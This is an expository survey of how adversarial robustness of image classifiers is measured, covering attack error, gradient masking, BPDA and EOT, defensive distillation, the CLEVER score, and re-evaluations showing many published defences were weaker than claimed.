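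In the undefended two-pixel network, the minimum distance is 0.125. With ε = 0.25, the network misclassifies half of all permitted images. With ε = 0.13, it misclassifies only 0.3% of them, all in one small corner. PGD still finds that corner because the network's output has the same slope everywhere, so every starting point leads there. On a curved network with hundreds of pixels, most starting points may lead somewhere else.

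Misses of this kind affect robust accuracy more than they affect distance. Suppose an image has a minimum distance of 0.39 and PGD finds an adversarial example only once the limit reaches 0.42. At ε = 0.4 the image wrongly counts as robust, but the attack error is only 0.42/0.39, or 1.08. If many images have minimum distances just below ε, robust accuracy at that ε can be ten points too high while the average attack distance is nearly right.

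Conversely, a network can look robust at one ε without being so. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that as many inputs as possible have their nearest adversarial example just within ε. PGD would miss many of these examples, even though they are within the permitted change. Running the attack at several limits makes such a network easier to spot, because its robust accuracy would fall steeply just above ε.

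### A pool of attacks comes closer

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a strong pool of attacks with MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. The pool's average distance was 4.09% above the verifier's on MNIST, with a spread of about two points, and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10, with a spread of about one point. If the attack error on MNIST rose from the bottom of its range before a defence to the top after it, the measured gain would be only about 4% too high.

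The study also found a strong linear relation between attack distances and true distances for every dataset, architecture and training method it covered. A tester could use this relation to correct the overestimate, but would have to derive the correction from networks small enough to verify. That correction may not hold for larger networks or other kinds of defence.

To help test new attacks, the study published the adversarial examples from both the verifier and the attacks as a dataset called UG100.

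### Ranking attacks without exact distances

On larger networks, researchers can only compare attacks with each other. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some with defences and some without. They allowed each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

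They took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image as the reference, and scored every attack by how close it came. The area under a curve of robust accuracy equals the average distance, so their score, called optimality, can be written as

optimality = (A·E − average attack distance) / (A·E − average reference distance)

Here A is the accuracy on unaltered images and E is the largest reference distance for any image. Misclassified images count as zero, and attack distances above E count as E. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%.

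An attack can have a high optimality without having a small error. For a model with 100% accuracy, an average reference distance of 0.05 and a largest reference distance of 0.2, an attack with an average distance of 0.06 overshoots by 20%, but its optimality is 0.14/0.15, or 93%. If the largest reference distance were 0.4, the same overshoot would give an optimality of 97%.

Even so, the differences between attacks were large. For L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, a version of APGD that tries several target classes scored 97.6%, and the weakest implementation of Carlini-Wagner scored 62.5%. That implementation found an error for only 86% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. Carlini-Wagner had done much better in 2017, but on a tiny network. Cinà and colleagues also had to shorten the attack to fit the budget of 2,000 passes.

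Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. For L1 changes on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and 26% in a library called ART. The ART version ran five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the budget before it could try smaller limits. For L2 changes on ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% with the original code, and the two versions had different default losses. The implementation can therefore matter more than the choice of attack, and an evaluation that names only the attack leaves it out.

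### How good is AutoAttack on large models?

Scionis and colleagues used a similar approach to test AutoAttack itself. They built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Their method started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model.

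With 12,000 queries, which attack was stronger at AutoAttack's usual limits depended on the norm. For L-infinity changes, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points of robust accuracy on average over the 13 test models. For L2 changes, the new ensemble was stronger by 1.5 points on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of the images.

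That ImageNet model had been trained against L-infinity changes, not L2 ones. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained only against L2 changes, the results of AutoAttack and the ensemble differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack seems to do better in the norm that a defence was built for, so a tester who wants to know whether a gain carries over to another norm should use additional attacks.

None of this shows how far the best result is from the true distance. Scionis and colleagues suggest that a tester can reject a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can't raise the new defence's curve, so that defence would also lose a comparison at 12,000. But a stronger attack could later lower the established defence's curve by more than the new one's, so the test shows only which defence looks better under these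 attacks.

When certified accuracy is close to accuracy under AutoAttack, as it is for the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for very few inputs. Large adversarially trained models usually have no useful certificate, so the attack error is unknown.

### When several attacks agree

Agreement between attacks is weak evidence that they are close to the true distance if they all depend on the same thing, though testers often rely on it. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that another group had defended by training it with a new loss function. They limited perturbations to 8/255.

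| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | 0.3% |

The first two results are identical, and both are about 90 points too high. The network's logits were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero, which stopped PGD at every step size. Dividing the logits by a million restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. FAB did not need this rescaling because it uses the logits directly.

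Attacks with different designs can also share a weakness. On the flat two-pixel network, Carlini-Wagner and FAB fail from the original image just as PGD does. Both terms of the Carlini-Wagner objective have zero gradient there, and FAB would have to divide by a gradient of zero. If a pool contained only these three attacks, each would look as good as the best attack available. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their own pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks, cannot fairly test a defence that hides its gradients. For such a defence, a failed Boundary Attack with a large budget is stronger evidence of robustness than another failed version of PGD.

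## How can a defence stop attacks without increasing the distance?

A defence can make attacks fail by hiding the direction in which adversarial examples lie. On the flat two-pixel network, an attack can overcome this by starting from random points. With a limit of 0.13 per pixel, about 70% of these points land outside the flat part, so five would all land inside it only about 0.2% of the time.

Other kinds of gradient masking are harder to get past. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design rather than being learned by the network during training. They describe three forms: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong; stochastic gradients, which change from run to run; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which are too small or too large to use.

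### Shattered gradients

A program computes a gradient in two stages. The forward pass runs the image through the network's layers. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the layers' rates of change. If one layer's rate of change is zero or undefined, the gradient at the pixels is useless.

Rounding can stop attacks without increasing the distance. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05, with halves rounded up, and passes the result to the undefended two-pixel network, whose margin is 0.5 − 2s. The rounded values are constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every image, and FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged. Random starts don't help, because the gradient is usually zero there too. Yet the nearest error on the undefended network, (0.125, 0.125), rounds to (0.15, 0.15), which the network still gets wrong. If both pixels are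 below 0.125, they round to at most 0.1 each and the margin is at least 0.1. The minimum distance is therefore still 0.125, and the true gain is 1.

Athalye and colleagues restore the gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker uses the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the layer that blocks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding barely changes an image, so the substitute can just return its input. In the example, this gives the gradient of the undefended network, and FGSM finds the error at exactly 0.125.

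An attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass. Using it on the forward pass too means searching for errors in a different model from the one under attack. When Athalye and colleagues did this, their attacks became many times less effective or failed completely.

Some defences need a less obvious substitute. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. Its designers attacked the defence with a method for discrete inputs and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by at most 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

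The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the combined model against the weaker attack, so the encoding weakened both its training and its evaluation.

### Random defences

Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random each time the model runs. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets a gradient that is correct for that run's version of the model, which may never be used again.

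Suppose a two-pixel network has margin 0.5 − 2s + r·(a − b), where a and b are the pixel values and a coin toss sets r to 3 or −3 on each run. If the attacker computes the gradient when r is 3, lowering a and raising b appears to reduce the margin. Since a is already 0, FGSM returns (0, ε). On the next run r may be −3, and the margin of that image is then 0.5 + ε, higher than before the attack.

The average gradient over the two values of r is −2 for each pixel, so an attacker who uses it raises both pixels. At (0.125, 0.125) the random term cancels and the network is wrong on every run. The network isn't wrong on every run for any closer image, so by this measure the distance is the same as on the undefended network.

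Expectation over Transformation (EOT) estimates this average by computing the gradient on several random runs at each step. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. In this example, ten runs would give the right direction for both pixels 98% of the time. Athalye and colleagues also used ten runs to attack stochastic activation pruning, a defence that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Its designers had tested it with a single-step attack that used the gradient from one run. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients and fixed a numerical fault in the backward pass, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a limit of 0.031.

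Another defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet photograph to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 at a random position, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. When the designers attacked a small fixed set of versions, the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They thought attacking many more was computationally impossible, but an attacker only needs a sample of the versions. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and they reduced accuracy to 0% with EOT.

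A random model can give the same image different labels, so its minimum distance depends on how often it must be wrong for an attack to count as a success. In the coin-toss example, an image at a distance of 0.1 causes an error on half the runs, so an attacker who can try several times needs a smaller change than on the undefended network. For the resizing defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

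Some defences combine jumps with randomness. One rebuilds a photograph from small patches of unaltered images, choosing the patches at random. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences with BPDA and EOT together.

### Long computations

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that "purify" an image in a long loop before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor for each step of the loop. If each step halves the gradient, 150 steps multiply it by 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero. If each step doubles it, the result is too large to store.

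PixelDefend is a purifier of this kind. It uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole purification loop, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which doesn't require differentiating the loop, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

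A third correction, reparameterisation, changes the variables the attacker searches over. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and replaces each input with the closest image the generator can produce. The attacker changes z rather than the pixels, looking for a generated image that is close to the original but that the classifier mislabels. An ideal version of the defence would return that image unchanged, since the generator can already produce it. The attacker therefore needs gradients only through the generator and the classifier, not through the loop that searches for the closest image.

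Athalye and colleagues found such images close to MNIST digits, so a perfect version of this defence would have an accuracy of 0%. The actual defence searches imperfectly for the closest generated image, and this changes the attacker's images enough that they are no longer misclassified. A separate attack with BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images, so the defence's accuracy under attack is at most 55%. This experiment cannot show how much of that accuracy comes from greater distances and how much from gradients that are still poor.

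### Defensive distillation

Gradients can also disappear when every operation is smooth. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed as a way to protect any network, changes only the training. It uses a version of softmax with a temperature T:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum over all classes j of exp(zⱼ/T)

Here z stands for the logits. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The method has four steps:

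1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities, again at temperature 100.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

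The gradient of the usual loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class. With two classes and a margin m, both entries have magnitude 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.0067 for a margin of 5 but about 10⁻²¹⁷ for a margin of 500. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the second value to zero.

Multiplying the undefended two-pixel margin by 1,000 has the same effect. The new margin, 500 − 2000s, gives every image the same label as before, so the minimum distance doesn't change. But the gradient of the usual loss at the starting image rounds to zero, so FGSM returns the original image. The gradient of the margin, in contrast, is −2,000 for each pixel, which has the right sign. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses differences between logits for this reason, and its search for the constant c compensates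 for their scale.

Papernot and colleagues' attack succeeded 95% of the time without distillation and 0.5% of the time with it. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the wrong label it targeted every time, with or without distillation. The table gives the average distances for this second attack, first for the easiest wrong label to reach and then for one chosen at random.

| Dataset and norm | Target label | Without distillation | With distillation | Measured gain |
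|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| MNIST, L2 | random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | random | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | random | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | easiest | 0.0092 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | random | 0.013 | 0.023 | 1.77 |

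The 0.002 may be a misprint, since every other distance rose. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. The MNIST results support this, as does another experiment in which they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The correlation between temperature and average attack distance was only −0.05, although an older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

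Several of the CIFAR-10 distances nearly doubled, so those results are less clear. Part of the increase may be attack error, and part may be variation between random seeds, since the distances come from a single pair of networks. Distillation may have moved adversarial examples somewhat farther away on CIFAR-10, but far less than a drop in attack success from 95% to 0.5% suggests.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on the distilled one. Images that barely crossed the first network's decision boundary often failed to transfer, so Carlini and Wagner required the wrong label's logit to exceed all the others by a set margin. A margin of 20 made nearly all the examples transfer between two ordinary networks, but transferring them to the distilled network took a margin of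 40. Such images lie farther from the original than necessary, so they prove that errors exist but give only a loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

Dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax should restore the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner suggest doing this to fix one older attack. But FGSM still failed on distilled networks with this change, and they could not explain why.

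### Zero gradients without a defence

Large logits can hide gradients even in undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. A residual network trained on blank and filled bubbles was almost perfectly accurate. When they ran PGD on 1,000 bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for every bubble.

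They traced the problem to the last layer. For one image, a related network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which made the probability of the wrong class about 10⁻⁴³, and the computer returned zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient. Graphics processors often use a less precise number format that can make the problem worse, but the problem also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Mahmood and colleagues warn that random starts do not reliably fix it, because the gradient can also be zero after the first step.

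They repeated the attack, using the difference between the two logits as the loss. The table shows robust accuracy under APGD for two residual networks, one of which was also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and filled bubbles | usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blank and filled bubbles | logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
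| With ambiguous marks | usual | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero. With the usual loss, the first network still appears perfectly robust at this limit. The second appears to become more robust as the limit increases, although a larger limit cannot make a network more robust.

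Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report masking in undefended classifiers. Such masking makes the distance measured before the defence is added too large, so the measured increase can be smaller than the true one.

Rounding can also spoil a gradient without reducing it to zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study how large the rounding error is relative to the gradient itself. They multiply all the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two highest, so that this gap always becomes t. They then choose t to keep the relative error small. With only two classes, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to

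t / (1 + eᵗ)

which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. That is only about 4% better than t = 1, the value in an earlier version of the method, so most of the benefit comes from rescaling the logits at all. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks with their loss than with the usual one or several based on logits.

Even a loss on logits can send an attack in a poor direction. Talluri's (2026) review of robustness testing, *AUTO-ART*, describes this problem, which Guo and colleagues call imbalanced gradients. The loss has several terms, and when one has a much larger gradient than the rest, the attack mostly follows that term. According to Talluri, an attack that treats the terms separately found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

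### Training that spoils its own attack

A network can learn to mask its gradients during adversarial training without being designed to, because weakening the attack used in training can reduce the loss. FGSM takes one step of fixed length, so a network trained against it only has to classify the image at the end of that step correctly, and can still misclassify images closer to the original.

A defence can stop an attack while bringing the nearest error closer. This happens in a two-pixel network with margin 0.3 − 2s + 4·ReLU(s − 0.2), where s is the sum of the pixel values. The margin falls from 0.3 at s = 0 to zero at s = 0.15, and becomes positive again after s = 0.25. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the image from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is again 0.3, so the attack fails. The undefended network misclassifies the image at (0.2, 0.2), so training on it would favour the defended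 network. But the nearest error is now at (0.075, 0.075). The defence has reduced the minimum distance from 0.125 to 0.075, which is a true gain (new distance divided by old) of 0.6.

| Attack with ε = 0.2 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | 100% |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0% | 0% |

PGD reaches the error on its fourth step, at (0.08, 0.08). FGSM would also find it with a limit of 0.08, so testing at several limits would reveal the error. The gradient at the starting image is nonzero and points towards the error, but it is misleading because it implies that the margin will keep falling, to −0.5 at the end of the full step.

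According to an earlier explanation cited in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), single-step training allows a degenerate solution in which a linear function no longer approximates the loss reliably. When this problem appears suddenly during training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. The model still does well against single-step attacks, but its accuracy under iterative attacks collapses.

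Single-step training does not always end this way, as the verified gains on FGSM-trained MNIST networks show. Weak robustness after such training does not prove masking either. For example, cascade adversarial training uses single-step examples made against the current model and stored iterative examples from an earlier one. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 15% for a perturbation limit of 0.015, compared with more than 70% for PGD training. Its designers had already reported 16%, because they had tested it with a strong iterative attack.

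Training with an iterative attack reduces the risk of gradient masking but may not remove it. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has separate terms for accuracy on unaltered images and for robustness to changes. Talluri reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found gradient masking in networks trained with TRADES, but only with certain settings for the batch size, the learning rate and the relative weight of the two terms. A real gain from TRADES in one study therefore does not guarantee one with different settings. Li and colleagues also proposed adding random noise to the training images to prevent the masking.

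### The CLEVER score

Since masking makes attacks fail, a measure that uses no attack might seem safer. CLEVER, a score introduced in 2018, estimates a lower bound on the minimum distance from the steepness of the network. If the margin can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, an error needs a distance of at least the margin divided by L:

score = the smaller of (margin at x) / L and R

R is the radius of the region around x in which L applies. For L-infinity distances, L is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in that region. On the undefended two-pixel network, the margin is 0.5 and L is 4, so the score is 0.125, which is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

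If L were exact, the score would be a certified distance. But finding the steepest point of a large network is hard, so CLEVER samples gradients at random points and estimates L using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If the samples miss the steepest points, CLEVER underestimates L, which makes the score too high.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that masking therefore inflates the score as well as attack distances. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, as in the rounding defence above. Every sampled gradient is zero, so L appears to be zero and the score rises to its maximum, R. On the two-pixel network with R = 1, the score would be 1, eight times the true distance.

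CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with narrow ramps satisfies the theory's conditions. Narrowing the ramps further can make the chance of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small. He also pointed out that rounding turns every function on a digital computer into a staircase or a constant. CLEVER's output does not indicate when this spoils the estimate, so a user cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust.

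CLEVER's developers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score avoids two common kinds of masking. It uses logits, which avoids the rounding in softmax, and it samples many random points, which makes it likely to escape a small flat region. The second point holds for the flat two-pixel network. With R = 0.13, ten samples would all miss the sloping part only about five times in a million. A single sample from the sloping part gives L = 4 and a score of 0.3/4, or 0.075, which is below the true distance of 0.125.

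Weng and colleagues added BPDA to handle staircase functions such as rounding. They applied the rounding to each sampled image, then took the gradient of the original network at the result. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network and measured L2 scores for the second most likely label. The average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 after reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. They concluded that neither change makes the network more robust.

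This answers the staircase example when the tester knows which layer to replace, and Weng and colleagues intend CLEVER for people who know how the defended network works. But numerical problems can also arise in layers nobody suspects, so replacing a layer does not answer Goodfellow's point about unnoticed failures.

BPDA can also miss a real increase in distance, because it computes the gradient as if the defence did nothing. If the two-pixel defence rounds to the nearest 0.1 instead of 0.05, at least one pixel must reach 0.15 to cause an error, so the distance rises from 0.125 to 0.15. CLEVER with BPDA gives 0.125 both before and after.

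A CLEVER score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the minimum distance, so it cannot replace a certified distance when calculating the smallest possible true gain.

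## Which reported gains disappeared under stronger attacks?

In three studies between 2017 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini and various co-authors re-tested 32 published defences and detection methods. Where a standard attack was not enough, they designed one for that method. They defeated or weakened 30 of the 32. The two that held up both use adversarial training.

### Ten detection methods

A detection method is meant to reject adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. An attacker then needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, so the minimum distance becomes the distance to the nearest such image. Adding a detector to an unchanged classifier can't reduce this distance, because it only rules out some of the images that worked before.

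In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a standard attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks built to evade each detector, five methods gave no gain, three gave a slight gain, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows average L2 attack distances for some of these methods.

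| Method | Dataset | Without it | With it | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Detector attached to inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |

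The last two nearly doubled the distance, although attack error may account for part of the increase. The kernel density method rejects an image if its activations in the network's last hidden layer are unlike those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, this method failed against the standard attack. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original photograph.

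The gain from another method depended heavily on the baseline. The method reduces each MNIST image to a few numbers that capture most of the variation between images, and classifies those. A network using 25 numbers per image had nearly three times the attack distance of the same kind of network using all 784 pixels. But this version, the hardest to attack, still had a smaller attack distance than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence, and was less accurate than a standard one. When Carlini and Wagner combined the same reduction with a convolutional network, the distance did not increase.

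### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two that came with proofs. They broke six of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly. The table lists the cases with both a reported and a re-measured accuracy for the same size of change. The limits on that size are in L-infinity, except for image transformations, which use relative L2.

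| Defence | Dataset | Limit | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

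The ninth defence was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

These defences failed partly because few designers had tested their own with adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of how a defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Newer defences still failed, so the lack of adaptive tests was not the only problem.

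### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and, using only well-known techniques, showed that every one performed worse than claimed. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity changes. The column for the original attack gives the published accuracy, or the accuracy Tramèr and colleagues found with a similar attack.

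| Defence | Limit | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
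| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference mixes each input with other images before passing it to a model that was already robust. It still has 43.9% accuracy under attack, but that model alone scored 42.5%, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

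EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision, was reported to have 13.5% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues measured 1.5% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031, so the true accuracy at the larger limit is also at most 1.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues reported distances for two defences. One compresses MNIST digits to protect them against changes to a small number of pixels, whatever the size of each change. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. The new attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model in earlier work, so the measured gain is a factor of about 1. The other defence detects altered speech recordings by checking that the transcript of the first part matches the start of the full transcript. It raised the median L-infinity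 distance from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536, a measured gain of a factor of 1.12.

Adding a defence to adversarial training can also leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps unpredictably when the image changes slightly. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone gives over 40% with the same architecture. The likely cause, as with thermometer encoding, is that the defence weakens the attack used in training.

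### An attack that stopped too soon

Some false gains have causes other than poor gradients. Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that a single change is less likely to fool them all. This design should not hide gradients. Its designers tested it with PGD and two closely related attacks, using ten steps, each one tenth of the perturbation limit.

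Ten such steps can move a pixel by the full limit only if they all go in the same direction, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the limit if any step goes the wrong way. PGD starts from a random point and may need to move a pixel by up to twice the limit, which ten steps cannot do. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, oddly, a version of the attack that starts from the original image tended to do better than PGD in the designers' results, and the shortage of steps may explain why.

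They improved the attack in stages, and accuracy at a limit of 0.01 fell each time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, but this did not mean that the remaining 10% of images were robust. The second attack, by Brendel and Bethge, found errors that PGD had missed. It starts from a distant image that the model misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

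### An attack with the wrong objective

Asymmetrical adversarial training trains one detector per class to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them. In the second version in the table, the model assigns an image to the class with the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to resist their attacks, because it was simple, its designers had built an adaptive attack, and nothing suggested gradient masking.

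The designers' attack aimed to maximise the highest score among the wrong classes. But the model misclassifies an image only if that score exceeds the correct class's score. Suppose the correct class scores 3, the best wrong class scores 1, and the acceptance threshold is 2. One change to the image raises these scores to 7 and 5, and another moves them to 2.5 and 3. The first does better on the attack's objective, with 5 against 3, but the label stays correct. The second causes an error that the model accepts. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore return a change that fails.

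Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn. Their attack raised that class's score relative to the highest competing score until the label changed, then raised it further to pass a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They think a much lower figure is unlikely, but they have no certificate that rules it out.

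### More than 50 models under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models in 2020. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

A drop in accuracy from 50% to 48% counts as a lower figure, but the defended model may still be far more robust than an undefended one. The result does show that overestimates were normal, and that they could be found without designing a new attack for each model.

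### Diffusion-based purification

Later work returned to purification, which tries to remove an attacker's changes before classification. A purifier can use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The purifier adds noise to the input, then uses the model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it.

Nie and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2022, and Lee and Kim defeated it in 2023. Lee and Kim also proposed an improved version, with 42.2% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. But Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested the new version only with the attack that had broken the old one. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to around 20%. Some of that difference comes from the larger limit, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

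These defences are hard to attack partly because they are slow. Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, and an attack has to run it many times. As Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018, a defence that only slows the search for adversarial examples does not make the model more robust.

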